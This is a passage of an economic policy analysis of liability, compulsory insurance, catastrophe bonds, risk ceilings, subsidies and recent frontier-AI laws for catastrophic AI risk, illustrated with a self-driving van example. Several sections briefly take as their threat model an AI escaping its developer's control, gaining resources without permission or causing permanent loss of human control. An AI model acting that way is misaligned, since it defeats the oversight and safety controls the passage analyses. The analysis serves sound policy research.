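Courts are unlikely to allow damages for small accidents that are high enough to account for a very large disaster. The alternative is to raise W, the most a developer can pay after the disaster. The van developer would do the $1,500 shutdown research if it had more than $3 billion to lose, but it has only $1 billion. Insurers, rival developers or investors could provide the rest. The extra money makes the vans safer only if it gives the developer a reason to do the research.

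### What an insurer has to see

Suppose the law requires the van developer to carry $4 billion of insurance against a disaster, and the premium equals the insurer's expected payout. If each van has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each year, the premium is $4,000 per van per year. The table shows what the developer pays for disasters under different arrangements, excluding the cost of research.

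| Arrangement | Cost per van without research | Cost per van with research | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, developer can lose $1 billion | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| $4 billion of insurance, premium reflects the research | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $4 billion of insurance, same premium either way | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Developer pays the first $1 billion, insurer the next $3 billion, same premium either way | $4,000 | $3,500 | $500 |

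The research saves the developer more than its $1,500 cost only if the premium reflects it. If the insurer can't see the research, full insurance is worse than none, because the developer no longer risks its own $1 billion. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Making the developer pay the first $1 billion restores the incentive it had without insurance but doesn't add to it.

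With $4 billion of cover, the insurer needs to recognise only three-quarters of the fall in risk, and with $6 billion, only half.

When the premium reflects the research, the developer makes the efficient choice, which is to do the research and deploy the AI, even if it pays only $100,000 for hitting a cyclist. The developer would still be too willing to replace human drivers, because the premium covers only $4 billion of a $10 billion disaster. Damages of $400,000 per cyclist would correct this, and a court is more likely to allow a multiple of four than a multiple of ten.

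The developer would not buy this much insurance voluntarily. The last $3 billion of cover costs $3,000 per van per year and benefits only the victims, since the developer can't lose more than $1 billion anyway. Most proposals therefore make the insurance compulsory.

### What the largest developers could pay

Some real developers are far richer than the van developer. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic held roughly $132 billion in cash and liquid investments at the end of June. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* says the company expected to receive another $79.4 billion from selling shares to the public in November. The total is about $211 billion, ignoring anything Anthropic has earned or spent since June.

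Victims of a disaster could not count on receiving all of this. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). It can cancel some of these contracts, but in a bankruptcy the remaining suppliers would compete with the victims for the company's assets. If a company had $200 billion, owed victims $300 billion and suppliers $500 billion, and paid everyone the same share of their claims, the victims would get $75 billion.

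Anthropic's market value was about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Much of that value would probably disappear after a disaster, before victims could collect it. But shareholders would still lose it, so they may have more reason to prevent a disaster than the company's ability to pay damages suggests.

In December 2025, Trout found little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof, but this conclusion depends on the size of the disaster. Trout used the most that commercial insurers will cover as a benchmark, to avoid guessing at potential liabilities. The largest single policies are in the low billions of dollars, and no company's total cover exceeds $20 billion. Anthropic could pay $20 billion from its own cash.

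Anthropic could not pay for the worst cases that *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses for comparison. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, which Anthropic could perhaps cover if its suppliers did not claim too much. But one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion, about 76 times the $211 billion.

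Insurance could therefore increase W a lot for a small developer but hardly at all for the largest ones. To make the largest developers safer, insurance will have to work mainly by changing what they know or how they cooperate.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers sell very little cover for AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. The largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but the head of the specialist insurer Testudo says no one sells it. In 2025 OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic had to use some of its own money for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

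Anthropic warned investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. This is partly because many losses could happen at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400–500 million from one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. They could not price a fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of simultaneous claims.

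Many insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, and AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Some new AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain, which could rule out many of the most capable models.

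These exclusions might make developers more careful about ordinary losses, because a company that can afford its own losses has more reason to prevent them when it is uninsured. The exclusions make less difference to disasters because, as Trout points out, existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure already, and they limit the payout for any single claim to much less than the policy's total coverage.

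Insurers often run simulations of an AI system before they agree to cover it, which is encouraging because a premium that reflects safety research would require this kind of testing. But insurers' access to information could backfire. David Sacks, who belongs to a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny executives personal liability cover over a safety problem reported inside the company. Executives might respond by fixing problems sooner, or by preventing anyone from reporting them.

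### Should liability follow insurance?

The proposals to expand insurance assume that lawmakers should choose the liability rule first and that insurance should follow. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that lawmakers should consider the cost of insurance before they choose the rule. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If the developer's insurer covers the same injuries, people pay for the coverage twice, once in their own premiums and again in the price of the product.

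Strict liability could then leave people worse off even if it prevented more accidents than negligence. For example, it might prevent an additional $200 of injuries per van per year but add $300 to the cost of insurance.

This is a serious objection to making developers pay for every ordinary loss, though it applies less to the cyclist, who doesn't buy the van and so doesn't pay its higher price. The objection is much weaker for disasters, because the victims' own insurers might be unable to pay and developers have so little cover that there is hardly anything to duplicate.

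### The nuclear model

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes adapting the nuclear industry's liability system to the most advanced AI. It would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. Its liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else. A company selling sensors to the van developer would then have no reason to leave the market the way DuPont left the implant market.

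The cap is meant to make the risk insurable. It improves on ordinary liability only if it is well above what the developer could pay by itself. For the van, a cap of $4 billion would make the shutdown research worthwhile, but a cap of $2 billion would not. The paper suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would reduce the use of AI without making developers more careful.

Compulsory insurance could also correct overconfidence. The developers that build the most may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay based on someone else's estimate of it.

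American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on insuring US nuclear plants against liability for harm to outsiders, also sends specialist engineers to inspect the plants and advise their operators. There had been too few accidents to calculate the risk from past claims, so the insurer modelled how accidents could happen.

The power companies also have a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that runs its own inspections. The institute once told a power company's board and the government regulator about warnings that its managers had ignored. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

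The Price-Anderson Act capped nuclear operators' liability and committed the government to cover some of the harm that private insurance would not. Trout would give the government a similar role for AI disasters too large to insure.

The nuclear record is good evidence that insurers can watch a dangerous industry closely. It is weaker evidence that they made the industry safer, because the plants also had a government regulator, and the threat of regulation helped make the industry's own inspections effective. The system would be hard to copy for AI mainly because an insurer, like a court applying Weil's formula, would have to judge research whose results nobody knows yet.

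The amounts are also a problem. A $200 billion cap would be ten times the most that any company can now insure.

### When insurers reduce risk

Trout's later analysis starts from two opposite effects of insurance. Moral hazard makes the customer less careful, while the insurer's inspections, conditions and pricing make the customer more careful. Insurance reduces harm overall only if something else had already made the customer too careless and the insurer can correct that.

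Trout finds that insurers have the most room to improve safety in rare, large accidents that hurt people other than customers. They have less to add when a product endangers its buyers, because customers can punish the company themselves. For advanced AI, Trout expects developers' inability to pay for harm to matter less than racing, overconfidence and the temptation to wait for rivals to do the research. A single disaster could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, and no developer takes its rivals' share of that damage into account.

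Insurers won't necessarily correct any of this. When they compete for customers, they may charge too little for risk, and they have little reason to pay for safety research that other insurers can use. Car insurers overcame the second problem by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings. Trout notes that a few large insurers could coordinate much more easily than millions of drivers.

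Trout therefore proposes compulsory insurance that covers only AI catastrophes, from a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the main developers. A developer could not set up its own insurance company, because then no outsider would examine the risk.

The van example shows why a single insurer could be important. Suppose four developers each run 10,000 vans, so each has a 1% yearly chance of disaster, and a mutual covers each of them for $4 billion. The shutdown research, which all four could use, would cost $15 million a year and lower the mutual's expected yearly payouts from $160 million to $80 million. The mutual would gain by funding the research itself, so it would not have to use premiums to reward any developer for doing it. It would only have to make sure that all four installed the system.

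Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from compulsory insurance, though it did not fund the study. The argument for a single insurer relies more on theory and other industries than on evidence from AI, because AI has no such insurer.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman would make the other developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. This is modeled on state guaranty funds, in which insurers cover the claims of a member that goes bankrupt. Developers would split the cost according to how risky they are.

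If the four van developers have $1 billion each, pooled liability would give victims of a $10 billion disaster $4 billion instead of $1 billion. But pooling gives the developer that causes the disaster no extra reason to protect its own vans. It would lose its $1 billion with or without pooling, so research used only on its own fleet still saves it just $5 million a year and costs $15 million.

Its rivals now benefit too. Each of them would also lose $1 billion if the developer's fleet failed, so the research saves each rival $5 million a year. The total saving is $20 million a year, which is enough for the rivals to press the developer to do the research or to help pay for it. If the shutdown system works in every fleet, a single developer saves $20 million a year by paying for the research and giving it away. Copying normally discourages safety research, but under shared liability it gives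 developers a reason to do it.

Friedman expects companies to respond by monitoring one another and sharing safety tools. Agreements to do this might raise antitrust concerns, so the law could include an exemption.

Friedman suggests measuring riskiness by factors such as computing power, model size and revenue. Doing the shutdown research would lower none of these, so a developer's share of the bill would stay the same. In the van example, the unpaid $9 billion is more than the rivals have, so one disaster would bankrupt all four companies, including the safest, however the bill was split.

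Friedman recognises that bankruptcy could be harmful if, for instance, the responsible company was close to a safety breakthrough. Rivals could start paying earlier, but this would bring back moral hazard. If they took over after the first $500 million, the developer's saving from protecting its own fleet would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million.

The plan also works only if a court first holds one company responsible and the other companies are solvent. If all four fleets used the same faulty software and failed on the same morning, no solvent rival would be left to pay.

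### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds raise money for compensation from investors before a disaster happens. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers do the same. Investors would put their money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a disaster met the bond's conditions, the money would go towards the victims, even if the developer had gone bankrupt.

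An independent index of each developer's safety practices would help set the return, so safer developers would pay less. The index is meant to meet the condition that the premium must reflect the research.

The bonds would be expensive. AI Frontiers assumes a 2% yearly chance of losing the money, for which investors would want a return of 10–14%, or five to seven times the expected loss. At the same ratio, $4 billion of cover would cost the van developer $20,000 to $28,000 per van per year without the shutdown research and half as much with it. Either way, the developer would go back to human drivers. Investors would want extra compensation partly because they have little data on AI disasters. A disaster would probably also make AI shares fall, so the bonds would lose money when many investors could least afford it.

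The bonds would also be small. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would cover $350–500 million, and AI Frontiers estimates that the market could later reach $3–5 billion. That might be enough for the van developer but not for a company like Anthropic. Even if better safety halved its payments, a developer would save only $5 million a year, far less than the hundreds of millions that AI Frontiers estimates the leading companies already spend on safety research and compliance.

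Deciding when to pay is another difficulty. Waiting for a court's verdict would be accurate but slow. Paying automatically after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to a set amount of resources without permission, would be faster, but developers might work on preventing that event instead of the disaster. Paying when losses across the industry pass a threshold would avoid disputes over who was responsible, but each developer would have less reason to be careful.

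The bonds might be more useful as a source of information. To set a damages multiple, a court needs an estimate of how likely a disaster is, and the price of a bond would provide a rough one. If investors want five to seven times the expected loss, a return of 14% implies a yearly chance of disaster between 2% and 2.8%.

### Harm beyond any fund

Some disasters would cost more than all of these arrangements together could pay. Five companies with $211 billion each would have about $1 trillion, a fifteenth of the estimated cost of the pandemic to the United States. According to Trout, all US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of around $1.1 trillion, and they also need it for hurricanes, fires and car accidents.

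If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, pay or receive damages. A larger fund would not help, because the developer's owners would lose everything regardless of the law.

Trout argues that insurance could still help indirectly, because precautions against smaller catastrophes may also make extinction less likely. This depends on smaller catastrophes and extinction sharing causes, much as a damages multiple depends on ordinary losses and disasters sharing them. Protecting power grids better against AI attacks, for instance, might do little to stop an AI that had escaped human control.

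Charging developers for extinction risk in advance avoids the problem that no one would be left to collect damages afterwards. Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium for risks that no private insurer can cover and spend the money on safety. At the value of life used earlier, the premium for a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would be $80 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic received from its share sale. Research that halved the chance would save the developer $40 billion a year, but only if the government could tell that the risk had fallen.

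## Regulating extreme risk or paying for the research directly

A regulator can require research that liability doesn't reward. For research aimed at extreme risk, Chen and Hua conclude that regulations limiting the risk "can perform better" than liability. In the van example, such regulations do perform better, as long as the research isn't too expensive.

### A limit on disaster risk

Suppose a regulator lets the developer deploy its AI only if each van's yearly chance of causing a disaster is at most one in two million, half the present level. The developer can either do the $1,500 shutdown research and deploy, or keep the human driver. If the developer pays injured cyclists only ordinary compensation, deploying is worth $0 to the developer and user together and human driving is worth −$5,000, so the developer does the research and deploys. The resulting social value is −$4,500, the best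 available. Liability alone reaches only −$5,000.

Under this rule, even a developer with no assets would do the research, because it couldn't sell the AI otherwise.

However, the rule doesn't make the developer pay for all of the risk that remains. After the research, expected disaster harm is $5,000 per van per year, and the developer bears $500 of it. If the research cost $2,500 instead of $1,500, deploying the AI with the research would have a social value of −$5,500, which is worse than keeping the human driver. The developer would still deploy, because its own total would be −$1,000.

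| Cost of the research | Rule with ordinary compensation | Best damages without a rule | Rule with damages of 5.5 times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | AI with research, −$4,500 | Human driver, −$5,000 | AI with research, −$4,500 |
| $2,500 | AI with research, −$5,500 | Human driver, −$5,000 | Human driver, −$5,000 |

Regulation alone is therefore better than liability alone in the first row and worse in the second. Using both is efficient in both rows, because regulation determines how much research the developer does and damages determine how much driving the developer gives to the AI.

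The multiple is 5.5 instead of 10 because the rule has halved the risk of disaster. For a $100,000 injury, a court would have to award $450,000 in extra damages, which is within the U.S. Supreme Court's single-digit guideline. But the court would have little reason to punish a developer that had obeyed the rule.

A fee could achieve the same result without a court. The developer would make the efficient choice in both rows if it paid the government $4,500 a year for each self-driving van, which is the value of the disaster harm that nobody could collect. It would still pay cyclists only for their injuries. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, similarly recommends that the state use liability fully, because it requires no estimate of expected harm, and add a tax only for the harm that liability misses. In Shavell's model, liability misses harm because some victims don't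 sue, while here it misses harm because the developer can't pay.

Another kind of rule could make ordinary liability work again. Suppose the regulator forbids the developer from sending a software update to more than one van in a hundred on the same day, and this limits the harm from a faulty update to $100 million. The developer can pay that in full, so neither a multiple nor a fee would be necessary. The rule would not help with a fault that was already in every van and appeared only in rare conditions. It would also delay urgent repairs.

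### Who knows the risk and who can pay

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983; journal version 1984) bases the choice between regulation and liability on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for all the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

The developer usually knows most about what its research could achieve, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. Shavell adds that liability also uses what victims know about how they were hurt. A disaster that has never happened has no victims to learn from, so this advantage is smaller for extreme risk. A regulator may also know more than a developer about some dangers. If four developers had each seen the same failure once, each might dismiss it as bad luck, while a regulator that received all four reports would see a pattern.

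Inability to pay favours regulation, for the reason the van example gives, and so does the chance of escaping a lawsuit. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the hypothetical example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model, and the chatbot gives patients dangerous advice. The patients could probably sue the local company, but it is unclear whether the American developer would owe them anything. National regulation is also limited by borders, because a regulator can keep a system out of its own market but can't make a foreign developer do research for the sake of people elsewhere.

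The cost of running each system is harder to compare. According to Shavell, lawyers and courts cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, but these costs arise only when someone has been hurt. A regulator has to inspect companies every year, including years without a disaster. For the fleet of 10,000 vans, the rule improves on the best damages by $500 per van, or $5 million a year, so inspections costing more than that would outweigh the gain. If the AI were worth $10,000 a year to each user, the gain would be $35 million and could pay for a good deal of inspection.

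Shavell concludes that liability suits the typical accident and that large hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. A single AI product can create both kinds of risk.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows when using liability and regulation together is better than using either alone. In the model, firms differ in how much harm they could do. Each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how this varies across firms, so it has to set one standard of care for everyone. That standard is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability lets each firm choose its level of care based on its own risk, but firms take too little care if victims don't always sue or the firm can't pay the full damages.

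For example, suppose three firms could each cause an accident, doing $1 million, $4 million and $9 million of harm respectively. The chance of an accident is $100 divided by what the firm spends on care, so spending $10,000 makes it 1%. The firms can pay damages in full, but victims sue only 64% of the time.

| Harm the firm could do | Efficient spending on care | Liability alone | Regulation alone | Both |
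|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $8,000 | $21,600 | $10,000 |
| $4 million | $20,000 | $16,000 | $21,600 | $16,000 |
| $9 million | $30,000 | $24,000 | $21,600 | $24,000 |
| Total cost to society | $120,000 | $123,000 | $129,600 | $122,500 |

Combining regulation with liability costs the least of the three methods. The regulator can lower its standard to $10,000, which corrects the safest firm's spending without burdening it, and rely on the threat of lawsuits to make the other two firms spend more.

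Now suppose victims always sue but no firm can pay more than $1 million. Under liability alone, each of the three firms spends $10,000, and the cost to society rises to $170,000. Regulation alone still costs $129,600, and adding liability changes nothing because regulation already requires every firm to spend more than liability would. Shavell proves that this holds generally when firms can pay very little of the harm.

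An AI disaster looks more like this second case, which suggests that regulation alone could be enough. But firms in Shavell's model choose only how careful to be, while the van developer also chooses how much to use the AI. The combination was better in the van example because damages for ordinary accidents affect how much the developer uses the AI, even when they don't affect its research.

### When nobody knows how well the research works

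The limit on disaster risk was set assuming that the shutdown research would succeed. A regulator could instead require the developer to spend $1,500 per van on that research, which is much easier to check. The two rules have the same result if the research succeeds, but not if it fails.

| Rule | Social value if the research works | Social value if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the risk before deploying | −$4,500 | −$6,500 (human driver, research money lost) |
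| Spend $1,500 on research before deploying | −$4,500 | −$9,500 (AI deployed at the original risk) |

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies the same choice for companies building the most advanced AI, where the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. A ceiling on the monthly risk fixes the danger, and the delay depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. If a rule instead fixes how companies divide their computing power, the delay is fixed and the danger depends on that productivity.

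Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's scenario, with an 18-month takeoff period and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The ceiling limits each of three companies to a risk of about 1.6% a month. The government also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. A company that put all its computing power into safety research would need about 17 months to close that gap, and it has 30. But if safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the company would need about 34 months, so it could not both stay under the ceiling and keep to its schedule. If it stayed under the ceiling, it would fall 25 months behind schedule, or 52 months behind if research were a quarter as productive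 as assumed.

Fixing the shares of computing power avoids this uncertainty about dates. One such rule in Gan's scenario gives safety research 25% and cuts capability research from 50% to 7.7%, which delays development by a year whether or not the safety research succeeds. But if the safety research is useless, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company operates each dangerous model along the way for longer and no more safely.

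This is a good argument for limiting risk directly wherever someone can measure it. For the van's shutdown system, an expert could at least run a simulated fleet failure. For loss of control over AI, nobody has a reliable way to tell a monthly risk of 1.6% from one of 5%, so experts would end up disputing whether a company had exceeded the ceiling. A ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to, because a company that stayed exactly at it could add a lot of risk over time. If all three companies did so for 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be about 77%. In Gan's simulated plans, the probability is only 2–8%, because the risk stays well below the ceiling for most of the period.

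Tran has a more basic doubt about rules made in advance. Some harms appear only when people use a system in ways its developer didn't expect, so no list of known risks will include them. Tran wants governments to focus more on compensating victims afterwards. This is a sound reason to keep liability alongside regulation for harm that somebody can pay for, but a weaker one for disasters that would exhaust any compensation fund.

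### Subsidies and relabelled research

The government could also pay for the missing research. The shutdown programme costs the van developer $1,500 per van and saves it $500, so a subsidy of just over $1,000 per van would make the programme worthwhile for the developer. Subsidising the whole fleet would cost about $10 million a year and reduce expected disaster harm by $50 million.

With ordinary compensation for cyclists, the developer would then do the research and deploy the AI, which is the efficient result. But the taxes that fund the subsidy also impose a cost. If raising a dollar cost the economy an extra 30 cents, funding the subsidy would use up $300 of the $500 per van that society gains compared with keeping the human driver.

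A subsidy also makes the AI cheaper to deploy, while a rule makes it more expensive. To keep the developer from using the AI too much, damages would therefore have to be 6.5 times the harm with the subsidy, compared with 5.5 times with the rule. Some of the money would go to developers that would do the shutdown research anyway, such as a company with $4 billion to lose.

The hardest part of subsidizing safety research is deciding which work qualifies. Suppose the government pays 70% of the cost of safety research, and the van developer already spends $2,000 per van on making its software brake more smoothly. If the developer relabels this work as safety research, it collects $1,400 per van and the risk of disaster stays the same. The developer might not even be lying, since smoother braking does prevent some collisions.

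AI companies could easily relabel product research as safety research, because alignment research can also make a product easier to sell. Gan notes that outsiders can tell whether a company's chips are training a model or serving customers, but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research. Companies could therefore use relabelling to satisfy a rule that reserves a quarter of all computing power for safety, just as they could use it to collect a subsidy.

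Paying for results would help where they are easy to test. The government could pay the van developer once the shutdown system stops a simulated fleet, whatever the developer calls the project. For research without a clear test, the government could pay only for work that the developer publishes. Companies are less willing to publish something that gives them an advantage over their rivals, so this requirement would discourage them from passing off product development as safety work. But some findings, such as ways of defeating a safeguard against biological weapons, would be too dangerous to publish.

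Publishing the research also allows one programme to protect everybody. If four developers with 10,000 vans each could use the same shutdown research, subsidising all four to do it separately would cost the government about $40 million a year. Doing it once in a public laboratory would cost $15 million, or $375 per van, and would free the developers' own researchers for other work. Paying one developer to do it and share the results would cost the government about $10 million.

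The developers would still have to install the system. Installing it saves each developer $500 per van, so they would do it voluntarily if it cost $300 but not if it cost $700. At $700, the government would also need a rule requiring installation, but a much simpler one, because an inspector would only have to check that the system is there.

Public funding is therefore most promising for extreme-risk research that every developer needs and none can profit from. It is less promising for work on the newest models, because only their developers have them. Limited computing power is another obstacle. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets up a consortium to plan a public computing facility called CalCompute, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The facility, which is still only planned, could let university researchers run larger experiments.

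### What the new laws require

Recent laws on the most capable AI systems deal directly with extreme risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. Unlike the rule in the van example, none of the four laws in the table sets a maximum probability for such an event.

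| Law | Who has the main duties | What it requires on extreme risk | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Incident reports to the state, no audit |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers of advanced models | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | No audit |
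| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of advanced models with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and implement it | Incident reports and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Incident reports to the EU's AI Office |

Under SB 53, each developer decides which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what to do about them. It must then follow its own framework, so it would have to do the shutdown research only if it had promised to. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024.

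The penalties are small too. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). If the van developer promised to do the shutdown research and then skipped it, it would save $10 million a year. Keeping the promise would save money only if the developer expected more than ten maximum fines a year for breaking it. Fines for broken promises also give developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

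New York came closest to the kind of limit Chen and Hua have in mind. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, banned the deployment of advanced models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The state later removed the ban and a requirement for yearly independent audits, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The ban set no numerical threshold, so someone would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable, much as a court does in a negligence case. But that decision could have come before any harm occurred, when the developer's inability to pay for it doesn't matter.

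Illinois restored the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits assess whether the developer complies with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted report, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's Landmark AI Safety Law to Address Catastrophic Risks*. An auditor would therefore catch a van developer that promised a shutdown system and didn't build one, but a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

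The text of the EU Act goes further, because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks, not only to describe how they manage them. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). California's threshold is ten times higher. But the EU Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain, and even its reporting duty is uncertain, because it depends on how regulators interpret the definition of a serious incident (Institute for Law & AI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

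Disclosure could still affect research by making liability work better. Chan treats regulation of medical AI partly as a way to change the record on which liability depends, and a published framework does this for advanced AI. If a court couldn't say what research a careful developer would do, it could compare the company's framework with its rivals'. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States for this reason. They cite a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for lacking a shutdown system even if every other developer lacked one too. But disclosure strengthens a negligence claim only up to the amount the developer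 can pay, so it helps least with the largest disasters.

### Evaluators inside the company

To limit extreme risk, a regulator would need to know much more than these laws require developers to publish. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues for giving government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models. One way to do this is to embed evaluators in the company, with much the same access as its employees, who report to people outside it.

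Embedded evaluators could see things that a yearly audit would miss. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most capable systems internally for long periods without any regulator seeing them. They also describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that organisations could follow formal safety procedures while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge. An evaluator in the meeting where somebody decided not to pursue a worrying test result would know about it, but an auditor who reads the final documents may never learn of it.

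This knowledge could make regulation cheaper as well as stricter. Suppose one van developer has the usual one-in-a-million risk of disaster and another has a risk of one in ten million. The shutdown research is worth $5,000 per van at the first developer and $500 at the second. A regulator that didn't know which developer was safer would probably require the research from both, which wastes $1,000 on each of the second developer's vans, or $10 million a year for 10,000 vans. An evaluator who could show that the second fleet was safer would save that money.

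Better knowledge of how well safety research works is also valuable in Gan's scenario. If a regulator must allow for research being only 69% as productive as assumed, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years under a plan that keeps both the ceiling and the deadline. If evaluators could rule out anything below the assumed productivity, the loss would fall to 4.1%. To do that, they would have to see which projects failed, and companies rarely publish those.

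Evaluators, like courts, could not observe the probability of a disaster directly, but they could tell a regulator whether a safeguard exists, how it performed in tests, and whether the developer's own staff think it works. They might hesitate to criticise a company that could end their access. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the evaluators itself and making their access a condition of deployment.
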